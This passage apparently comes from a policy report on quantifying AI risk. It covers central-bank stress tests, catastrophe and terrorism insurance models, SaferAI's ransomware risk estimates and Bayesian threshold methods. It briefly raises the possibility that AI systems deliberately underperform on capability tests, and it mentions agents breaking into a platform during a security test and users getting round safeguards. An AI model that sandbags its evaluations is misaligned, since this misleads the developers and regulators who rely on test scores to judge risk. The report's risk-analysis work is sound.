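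In April, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's warnings grew stronger over the following months. In July, The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026) reported the Bank's concern about AI-driven market exuberance, corporate debt and cyber threats. Of these risks, a crash in AI shares is the easiest to model because ordinary stress tests already include falling prices and company defaults.

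Stress tests of bank capital are poorly suited to AI-driven cyberattacks, because a bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to make payments. In August, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey told G20 finance officials that the most advanced models could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out at scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026) quotes him as warning that these risks "will not respect national borders".

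The Bank has decided to test for such attacks but has not yet done so. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that in October the Bank was still considering an AI stress test while it ran one on private markets. In November it announced that its 2027 operational resilience test, which examines whether firms can keep essential services running or restore them in time, would include threats from advanced AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once. These plans cover attacks and disrupted services, but the committee had also asked for a test of how automated trading could destabilise markets. In the United States, the Fed's 2026 test was again built around a severe recession.

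### Harms that feed one another

Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also believes linked shocks have become more likely. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) extends a similar concern to society as a whole. Bales argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, accidents, unemployment and easier access to biological weapons. These harms will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. The combined damage could then cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, which Bales, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This definition includes both extinction and a permanent global dictatorship.

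Bales assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to respond, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. The argument therefore does not depend on a rogue superintelligence. Bales claims only that a catastrophe under these conditions is plausible enough to study, and deliberately sets aside ways AI could reduce the same harms, for example by strengthening cyber defence.

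Two shocks together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a cyberattack that closes a bank's app would lead customers to withdraw 2 per cent of deposits, and a false rumour of insolvency would lead them to withdraw 3 per cent. A bank with enough cash to repay 10 per cent of deposits would survive either shock, and would survive both if total withdrawals were 5 per cent. But if the app is down when the rumour spreads, customers can't check their balances and may take the outage as proof that the bank is insolvent. If they try to withdraw 20 per cent, the bank runs out of cash.

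A risk model of the wider argument would need a figure like that 20 per cent for every important interaction between harms. Six harms form 15 pairs, and 57 combinations of two or more. The model would also need a common measure of damage, the order and timing of events, and the cases where AI reduces a harm. Bank modellers can at least look up the size of a loan between two banks, but there is no similar record of how much unemployment makes people more receptive to disinformation, or how much disinformation weakens the response to a pandemic.

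The most practical starting point is pairs of harms for which data exist. Banks have records of withdrawals after past outages, social media companies can trace how rumours spread, and intelligence agencies may know whether an attacker intends to combine an outage with rumours. A system-wide exercise could test how banks and authorities respond to both shocks at once. Even a good model of such a crisis would cover only the early part of Bales's argument. The last part, from a severe crisis to one from which humanity never recovers, has no precedent on which to base estimates.

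## Hurricane and terrorism models, and a proposed AI equivalent

Bank supervisors can test banks against a severe recession without estimating how likely it is. Insurers set the price of hurricane cover in advance, so they need to estimate how likely a loss is as well as how large. Past claims are a poor guide because the worst storms are rare and people keep building on the coast. Specialist firms have therefore sold computer models of catastrophes since the late 1980s, and they extended the method to terrorism after 2001. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, wants the US government to run a version of the government's terrorism exercise for AI.

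### From a storm to a loss curve

A catastrophe model has four parts. The hazard part is a catalogue of thousands of simulated storms, each with a track, wind speeds and a yearly frequency. The exposure part lists each insured building's location, construction and value. Damage functions give the share of a building's value that a given wind would destroy. The financial part applies deductibles and policy limits to work out what the insurer pays.

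Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 identical houses, and owners pay the first $6,000 of any damage. The catalogue has only three storms. At most one strikes in a year, and each damages every house equally.

| Storm | Chance per year | Damage per house | Insurer's loss | Chance per year of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | $9,000 | $3 million | 12.4% |
| Strong | 2% | $60,000 | $54 million | 2.4% |
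| Extreme | 0.4% | $180,000 | $174 million | 0.4% |

The last two columns give the loss curve, the kind of curve Kaplan and Garrick recommended. Insurers would call $174 million the 1-in-250-year loss. Multiplying each loss by its chance and adding the results gives an average annual loss of $2.08 million, so the insurer must charge about $2,080 per house before expenses and profit.

If scientists conclude that the extreme storm is twice as likely as they had thought, the average loss rises by a third, but the storm itself still costs $174 million. An insurer can therefore know how much money it needs to survive a disaster without knowing what to charge for covering it.

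Real curves can be much steeper. For the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), Treasury staff used a commercial cyber model to simulate a ransomware worm hitting the customers of 61 insurers. The 1-in-50-year loss was zero, the 1-in-100-year loss was $3.3 billion and the 1-in-1,000-year loss was $49.2 billion. The average annual loss was $239 million, about 6 per cent of these insurers' cyber premiums, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss would equal nearly twelve years of premiums. The WannaCry worm of 2017 cost insurers an estimated $60 million, so the largest losses on this curve are model estimates rather than observed losses.

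### Florida's hurricane commission

Two hurricane models can estimate different losses for the same houses, and homeowners pay more if their insurer uses the model with the higher estimate. In 1995 Florida set up a public commission to judge the models. One of its purposes, under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, is to resolve "conflicts among actuarial professionals". An insurer may use a private model to justify its rates only after the commission has found that the model meets published standards.

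The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology sends specialists to examine each model at the modeller's office. Its *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the model from Verisk, a large insurance data company, records a four-day visit in March 2025 and another session in April. Modellers can show the reviewers their trade secrets because state law exempts these from public-records requests. The Florida Senate's *OGSR/Hurricane or Flood Loss Models* (2019), an analysis of a bill to keep this exemption, explains that the exemption also covers secrets given to the state insurance regulator and the consumer advocate, so these officials can inspect the model on behalf of homeowners, who cannot inspect it themselves.

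Florida also pays for a public model, which Florida International University runs. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, insurers supply loss and exposure data for it, and the commission reviews it by the same standards as private models. The regulator can use it to check an insurer's proposed rates, much as the NRC checks utilities' reactor models against its own.

The system depends on having qualified reviewers. In June 2025, the commission wrote to Moody's, another modeller, about an update to its software platform, which also needed the commission's approval. The letterhead listed the seats for experts in meteorology, statistics and insurance finance as vacant. A similar body for AI could copy the confidentiality rules and site visits, but it would have no equivalent to a century of storm records to compare a model with.

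### Terrorism insurance after 2001

A 2006 estimate put insurers' losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $32.5 billion. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, paid roughly two-thirds of this and then stopped covering terrorism. Insurers also stopped covering it where state law allowed. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to sharing large losses.

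The government starts sharing losses once the industry's losses reach $200 million in a year. Each insurer pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business, and the government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. If the industry's total losses are below a set amount, $58.7 billion in 2026, the Treasury must recover 140 per cent of what it spent through a surcharge on commercial policies. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion in a year, and insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing for them.

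In return, insurers must report their premiums, prices, reinsurance and the location of what they insure. A private statistical firm collects the data and passes them to the Treasury in combined or anonymous form. This annual "data call" has been compulsory for all but the smallest insurers since 2017. As part of it, larger insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. The attack changes every year (Federal Register, 2026).

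In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and attack a cloud provider with malware. Insurers estimated losses of about $14.6 billion, of which the government would pay $4.8 billion. Property damage and injuries to workers made up only about $1.6 billion of the losses, and the rest came from the cyberattack. The Treasury asked for an estimate of the attack's cost but not its likelihood.

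### Modelling an attacker who adapts

Insurers can limit their terrorism losses without estimating how often attacks happen. Testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in 2006 gave the example of a company that insures no more than $500 million within any 400-metre radius. Such a company can also calculate its losses from a truck bomb at a particular address, but it needs an estimate of attack frequency to set a premium.

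Gordon Woo, an analyst at the modelling firm RMS, told Congress that terrorism is hard to model partly because terrorists look for weak targets, so protecting one building moves some of the risk to another. *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005) gives the example of Istanbul, where terrorists scouted the well-protected American consulate but bombed the British one and a bank in 2003. Modellers use game theory to estimate where terrorists would attack, assuming that they want to cause the greatest loss and take security into account. Unlike hurricanes, attacks don't recur at random, because governments tighten security after a big one.

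RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, written in 2013 when Congress was debating whether to renew the programme, describes a model with more than 90,000 simulated attacks. RMS assumes that plots with more members are more likely to leak. For example, if each member has a 10 per cent chance of giving the plot away, a two-member plot stays secret 81 per cent of the time and a ten-member plot 35 per cent of the time. RMS based its overall frequency on court convictions, which showed about 30 major plots in the decade after 2001, and on the few plots that police had missed.

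RMS, which sold the model and so had an interest in defending it, argued that this made the frequency of attacks "quite narrowly bounded". It had no access to classified information and thought it didn't need any, because its job was to estimate the rate of attacks, not to stop them. But convictions are a biased sample. They leave out plots that governments disrupted without a trial, and they overrepresent careless plotters, who are easier to catch. An intelligence agency could help correct this bias without naming suspects.

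*Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2006), a report by a group of American financial regulators called the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, found that insurers had become much better at measuring how much they could lose in one place, but had "limited confidence" in models of how often attacks would happen.

Even the loss estimates are reliable only for conventional bombs. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2008) reported that insurers could not reliably estimate the severity or frequency of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. RMS's loss estimates for an anthrax attack on Philadelphia ranged from $44 billion with 1 kilogram of anthrax to $216 billion with 75 kilograms.

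AI could also undermine the way RMS estimates frequency. If an AI system did the work of eight members of a ten-person plot, the plot in the illustration would be more than twice as likely to stay secret. Estimates based on convictions from before such systems existed would then understate the risk.

### Carpenter's proposal

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed a data call for catastrophic AI risks, in which the government would describe a disaster in detail and insurers would estimate its cost, as in the terrorism programme. War games about AI already exist, including RAND's exercises on loss of control, but they do not produce systematic estimates of losses. Insurers have the actuaries and records to produce such estimates, and the government can compel them to take part. More than 700 companies may have answered the mandatory terrorism data call in 2017, whereas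 57 firms took part in a voluntary exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

AI catastrophes have no loss history, but Carpenter and his co-authors argue that insurers can reuse what they know about cyberattacks and epidemics, which do similar damage whether or not AI helped cause them. That knowledge helps insurers estimate severity but not frequency, which AI may change most. Carpenter and his co-authors also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. The existing data call could not do this, because insurers must assume that the attack has happened. To judge plausibility, the government would have to add a question about probability and give respondents evidence from AI developers, who have no part in the terrorism exercise.

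They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and that the market for terrorism insurance is now thriving. But that market still depends on the government. The Federal Insurance Office concluded in June 2026 that private insurers still could not absorb the risk.

Insured losses are also only part of the harm. WannaCry caused about $4 billion in economic losses, of which insurers paid 1.5 per cent. The terrorism data call usually leaves out liability claims because they are hard to predict, but lawsuits against developers and their customers could be a large part of the cost of an AI disaster.

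Simply adding AI scenarios to the terrorism programme would leave out accidents and ordinary crime, because the programme pays only for attacks meant to coerce the public or the government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in the case of cyber insurance that terrorism is probably a small fraction of the risk companies want to insure, and wants a separate federal programme (FDD, 2026).

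Correlated losses are a harder problem for AI insurers. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that many customers rely on a few model providers. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If claims are independent, they average $10 million a year and exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If one fault in a shared model triggers all the claims at once, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion about once a century.

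Some harms would exceed the capital of the whole insurance industry. RMS estimated that a small nuclear explosion in Chicago would cost insurers $530 billion, at a time when all American property and casualty insurers together had about $600 billion of capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but take their money if a defined disaster happens. These bonds would bring in more capital, but investors would still need an estimate of the disaster's probability to price them, and no bond could compensate for a disaster that destroyed the financial system.

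### Who pays for the model when liability has a limit

Nuclear power already has a way to share losses too large for one company. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the law for which Congress had wanted Brookhaven's worst-case estimate, limits what the industry must pay after an accident. A pool of private insurers provides $500 million of cover for each site. If the damage is greater, every operator pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, regardless of whose plant had the accident. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide who pays for anything above that.

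This mutual arrangement gives operators a reason to care about one another's plants. Suppose each reactor has a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that uses up the whole $16 billion. An operator with one reactor would owe an average of about $1.6 million a year. Halving the risk at its own plant would save it about $8,000 a year, while halving the risk at every plant would save it nearly $800,000. This gives operators a reason to pay for shared data and research, although the prospect of losing a plant worth billions is a much stronger reason to study their own plants.

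The limit, however, weakens the incentive to model the worst accidents. An accident that does $200 billion of damage costs the industry no more in liability than one that does $16 billion, so operators and their insurers gain little from finding out how likely the larger one is. Taxpayers paid for Brookhaven's estimate, the Reactor Safety Study and NUREG-1150. If Congress capped AI developers' liability, it would also have to fund models of the worst cases or charge the developers for them.

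*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani co-founded a company that insures AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The insurer would have only a handful of members, so each would bear a large share of any loss and have a strong reason to inspect the others. But they could not spread a loss as widely as the owners of 95 nuclear reactors can.

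### Insurers are pulling back from AI

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) calls for government measures to build a market for AI insurance. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Since 2018, however, Munich Re has sold cover against AI systems that perform badly.

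GovAI thinks that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry works together on incident data, catastrophe models and standards. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that fire insurers encouraged brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and argues that insurers could promote safer AI in the same way. But fire insurers encouraged brick because they had to pay when houses burned. An insurer that excludes AI claims has little reason to pay for a model of AI risk, and it doesn't collect the claims records that would make such a model more accurate.

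## Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the easiest large AI risk to quantify because they happen every day, and police, insurers and security firms have years of records about them. The most detailed attempt came from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The co-authors include people from Cisco, the think tank RAND and several universities, but none from a leading AI developer or a government agency, and they worked almost entirely from public data.

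### Six steps

Murray and colleagues began by choosing scenarios. They combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possibilities and kept a handful that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. The final nine range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Others involve gangs that demand ransoms and state hackers who cut off a region's electricity.

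The team then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They broke the chance of success down by the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. An attempt fails if any step fails.

The third step is to estimate baselines, meaning the risk if attackers had no useful AI. These draw on crime statistics, industry surveys and past cases, and an outside expert reviewed each one. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers would catch large errors, although the team tested only one person.

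Next, the team looked for test scores that could indicate how much an AI system would help. It considered about two dozen public tests and chose Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

Experts then estimated the AI's effect by judging how likely a gang with full access to the AI would be to get through a given step if a particular task were the hardest the AI could solve. Their answers for five tasks of increasing difficulty give a rough curve from test score to risk, so an analyst can estimate the risk from a new model's score without consulting the experts again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, expressed the hope that tests and experiments would eventually inform risk models more directly and reduce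 the reliance on expert judgement.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so it never mixes one expert's optimistic estimate for one step with another's pessimistic estimate for the next.

### A ransomware gang in numbers

In one scenario, gangs of about ten professionals break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. To count these gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups. About 40 per cent of the groups attack firms of this size, 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, and the team estimated that each makes about 200 attempts a year.

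An attempt has to get through nine steps that can fail. The most likely chances of success are 60 per cent for getting into the network, 50 per cent for running malicious code there, and between 65 and 90 per cent for each of the rest:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

Each successful attack costs about $0.8 million. Four-fifths of this is recovery and lost business, and the rest is ransom. The yearly harm is therefore

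10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million.

The team also published estimates for the same gangs using AI, produced by an AI model playing the part of security experts. The table's figures are calculated by multiplying the most likely values, as in the baseline. The middle column is for AI with the best test scores known in October 2025, and the last column is for AI that can do nearly every task in both tests.

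| | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

The chance of success accounts for more of the increase than any other factor, because small gains at most of the nine steps multiply. No single step gets much easier. With the AI of October 2025, for example, the chance of getting into the network rises only from 60 to 66 per cent.

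Multiplying the most likely values shows how the model works but not how uncertain its estimate is. In the full simulation, the most likely value for yearly harm with the AI of October 2025 is $103 million, with a 90 per cent range from $9 million to $1.75 billion. This range covers only uncertainty about average yearly harm, so it does not give the chance of an unusually bad year. Murray and colleagues think the method probably underestimates risks in which rare disasters cause most of the harm.

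Some of the uncertainty comes from ambiguous records. Published figures for two large ransomware operations, LockBit and RansomHub, suggest three to six victims a year per affiliate. Murray and colleagues took this to mean three or four per person, which gives a ten-person group 30 to 40 victims a year. But elsewhere they define an affiliate as the whole group, which would then have only three to six. The model's 200 attempts produce about 13 victims, so the baseline could be several times too high or too low, depending on whether an affiliate is a group or a person. Police who have seized a gang's servers may be able to see who used each account and how many attempts failed.

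### Nine people and five personas

The team approached 43 human experts, nine of whom also estimated the ransomware scenario. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering five tasks for each of ten factors, then discuss them and make them again. They disagreed most about numbers with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs. Some experts doubted that AI would bring in many more gangs, because a newcomer needs a criminal reputation as well as technical skill. Others expected newcomers to operate without affiliation, using old ransomware code that anyone can download.

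Experts whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's should usually be less certain of them. To test whether they were, the team correlated each expert's distance from the group with the width of the expert's stated range. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts took account of disagreement and others hardly did. One expert's estimate of a factor with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

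Nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, more than busy specialists can provide, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five security professionals with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

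The close match on probabilities makes AI-simulated experts useful for a first draft, but the five personas share one model, so their estimates are not independent. If the model misunderstands how ransomware gangs work, all five personas probably will too. Their estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, which could reflect real agreement or too little variety among the personas. They sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could do a harder task, although the instructions stated that it could also do all the easier ones. Using one developer's model to estimate the danger of AI models, including that developer's own, may also create a conflict of interest.

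Eight of the nine scenarios have only AI-simulated estimates of AI's effect, which one human expert checked for implausible values. According to these estimates, the AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven scenarios, most of all for amateur invoice fraud, and lowered it in two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The rationale in the simulations was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the simulated ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which removes the small chance of very high values and so lowers the average. At least part of the apparent fall therefore comes from the shape of the ranges. Across the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

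The scenario closest to a catastrophe is an attack on a large electricity company that cuts off about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in losses. It is one of the eight scenarios without human estimates of AI's effect, and most of the evidence about the state hackers who might attempt it is secret. The best-supported numbers are for ransomware, which causes many losses of about $1 million each. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions yet.

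### Forty-five pairs

Multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds only if each figure is for attackers who have completed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at any step 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 per cent of the time. Averaged across all gangs, the chance of success at each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages for a five-step attack gives 3 per cent. The true figure is about 30 per cent, because the skilled gangs complete all five steps 59 per cent of the time and the unskilled gangs almost never do.

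Murray and colleagues reduced this problem by asking the experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded. An expert who follows this instruction will picture mostly skilled gangs by the later steps, but the instruction is easy to forget. The model also omits some other connections. For example, an easier attack should attract more gangs, but the simulation draws the number of gangs and the chance of success separately. If high values of both tend to occur together, the model underestimates the average harm.

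Modelling every connection soon becomes impractical, because n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The ransomware scenario asks experts to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which takes 50 judgements. Judging how strongly each of the 45 pairs is related at every level would add another 225. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume the parameters are independent and that this is rarely justified. A practical compromise is to model the few shared causes that matter most, such as a gang's skill.

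If test scores understate what an AI can do, because of careless testing or deliberate underperformance, estimates of how much it helps attackers will be too low at many steps and in every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once a risk model includes it. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely it is, because the developer knows best how thoroughly it tested its own AI.

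### The probability of crossing a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using risk modelling to estimate the probability that AI has pushed a cyber risk over a stated threshold, and updating that estimate as evidence comes in. Several AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities, but many of these rely only on capability tests or a narrow set of threats and have little evidence behind them. The paper illustrates its method with AI-assisted phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money.

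The tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects. Each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Analysts can include defences, such as email filters, as well as attackers' abilities. When they learn something about one item, they recalculate the probabilities of the others.

In an invented example, a regulator requires an audit if it is more than 50 per cent likely that AI has doubled phishing losses. It starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. An AI developer then reports that its model's messages fool most volunteers. If this result is three times as likely when losses have doubled as when they haven't, the odds triple and the probability rises to 25 per cent. Banks then report a jump in fraud, which is six times as likely if losses have doubled. The odds become

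1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2,

or a probability of 67 per cent, and the regulator orders the audit. Neither report would have been enough alone, since the banks' evidence without the developer's gives only 40 per cent. This calculation assumes that the reports are separate pieces of evidence. If the developer and the banks had both relied on the same fraud survey, multiplying by both 3 and 6 would count it twice.

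SaferAI's method also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply and combine estimates for the steps of a particular attack. It is useful for questions about money and priorities. For instance, if better antivirus software cut the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 40 per cent, the ransomware gangs' yearly harm would fall by a fifth, or about $20 million. The threshold method is better suited to deciding whether the evidence now justifies a pause or an audit. However, somebody has to choose the threshold, and the probability of crossing it does not show how far the risk exceeds it. Neither method yet gives the total risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks, because SaferAI's scenarios are too narrow to add up to it and the phishing example covers only one kind of attack.

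Bayesian networks have technical limits too. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues add that if two teams model the same attack with different structures, comparing their results is itself a problem. A government and a company that build separate models would therefore need to agree in advance on at least a few outputs to compare.

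### Old tests and new attacks

The first difficulty in keeping these models current is interpreting test scores. SaferAI's curve assumes that an AI that can do a hard task can also do every easier one. When SaferAI ran its simulations, the best system on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To convert these results into a single level, SaferAI added up the five ranks, which gave 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks have nearly the same total, 105, so it treated the system as able to do those 14 tasks and nothing harder. The system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

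Scores also go out of date quickly. On Cybench, the best results rose from about 20 per cent in early 2025 to more than 50 per cent by autumn. Once models solve nearly everything on a test, the risk estimate based on it stops rising, even if the danger is still growing. Harder tests help only for a while, and each new one requires another round of expert estimates.

By the summer of 2026, AI had changed too much for the October 2025 column to be a good guide. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had released systems that could find flaws in software and infrastructure at scale. Months earlier, the simulated experts had judged that AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated attacks on a large electricity company, but they expected such help from an AI that could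 solve the tests. The last column of the table is therefore probably closer to the present. The ransomware baseline also assumes that gangs mostly exploit publicly known flaws, because finding new ones is expensive. If AI makes new flaws cheap to find, firms that install every update promptly could become victims too.

The scenarios also assume a human attacker. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that their selection favoured familiar attacks, but argued that new kinds would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, an attack that no criminal or state had launched. A model that starts by counting gangs would not have included this attack, although one break-in does not show that such attacks cause much of the total harm.

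Two other assumptions push the estimates upwards. The first is that attackers can use an AI system as if it had no safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed this because determined users could still get round the safeguards on leading models. The second is that attackers adopt AI while defenders change nothing. If defenders used AI to cut the attackers' chances of success by a fifth at just three of the nine steps, the harm in the middle column would fall by almost half, from about $260 million to $130 million. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but that affects how long the gap lasts more than whether defenders respond.

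### Who has the missing numbers

Better evidence exists for most parts of the ransomware model, but different organisations hold it.

| Input | What the public model used | Who could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Press and industry reports | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Attempts per gang | Victim counts and a guess at working hours | Police with seized records; security firms |
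| Success at each step | Industry surveys and judgement | Security firms; large companies that are often attacked |
| Help from AI | Two public tests and judgement | AI developers |
| Harm per success | Surveys of victims | Victims, insurers, authorities that receive confidential reports |

The most useful missing numbers are the share of known attackers who use AI and how much more often they succeed than attackers who don't. Estimating these requires evidence from both AI developers and governments. Only developers have records of customers who try to use their services for hacking, and the test results that would let analysts estimate a risk before a model's release. Intelligence on foreign state hackers and victims' confidential reports of attacks are held only by governments.

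Some of this evidence will become harder to collect. Databases of software flaws usually do not record whether an attack involved AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that as AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, attacks without it will become too rare to provide a baseline. Researchers would then have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have AI with those who don't, which is practical for simple attacks but not for state espionage. Governments and security firms could start recording the use of AI in attacks now, while attacks without it are still common.

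Outside records could also show whether the model is right. Murray and colleagues expect threat-intelligence firms and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon to be able to see large changes in how often attackers try particular steps and how often they succeed. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve BountyBench. But ransomware also varies a lot for other reasons. Worldwide ransom payments fell by 36 per cent in 2024, for example, so a rise of a quarter, as in the table, would be hard to attribute to AI.

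In July 2026, the White House announced a group that brings AI developers together with companies that run essential services, according to Claims Journal. President Trump had ordered its creation in June and assigned the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Members share information about software flaws that advanced AI has found and coordinate their responses, partly to avoid duplicating work. The group includes developers of open-source models, but the government did not name the companies involved.

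The announced exchange is shared data as defined at the start of this report, and it could improve two inputs. Data on how many flaws AI finds and how long companies take to fix them would help analysts estimate how easily attackers can get in, and would let them replace the assumption that defenders do nothing with a measured response. The exchange does not cover misuse records, unreleased test results or intelligence about attackers, so the number of gangs and their use of AI remain as uncertain as before. The group could add these later in combined form, such as the number of hacking attempts that developers blocked each month and the number of active gangs known to agencies, without naming a customer or a source.

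## Models of AI-assisted biological and nuclear weapons threats

Cyberattacks happen every day, but biological attacks are so rare that modellers have almost no past cases to count. Much of what governments know about them is secret, and researchers often withhold details that could help an attacker. One early public attempt to model this kind of risk predates modern chatbots and deals mostly with laboratory accidents.

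### A thousand pages on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Such experiments give a pathogen new or stronger traits, for example to learn what would make it spread more easily. Accidents at federal laboratories that summer had raised doubts about safety, although none of them involved this research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology and so had a stake in the result, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel, advised on the design of the assessment.

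*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes Gryphon's eight-month study of accidents, malicious acts and benefits. For accidents, Gryphon used fault trees to model how a pathogen could escape from a laboratory. A second model simulated whether health authorities would contain the first outbreak, and a third simulated its spread around the world. Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection by the chance that the outbreak escapes control and by the harm of a global outbreak. Where the scientific literature had gaps, Gryphon interviewed laboratory staff, for example about how often they do a given experiment.

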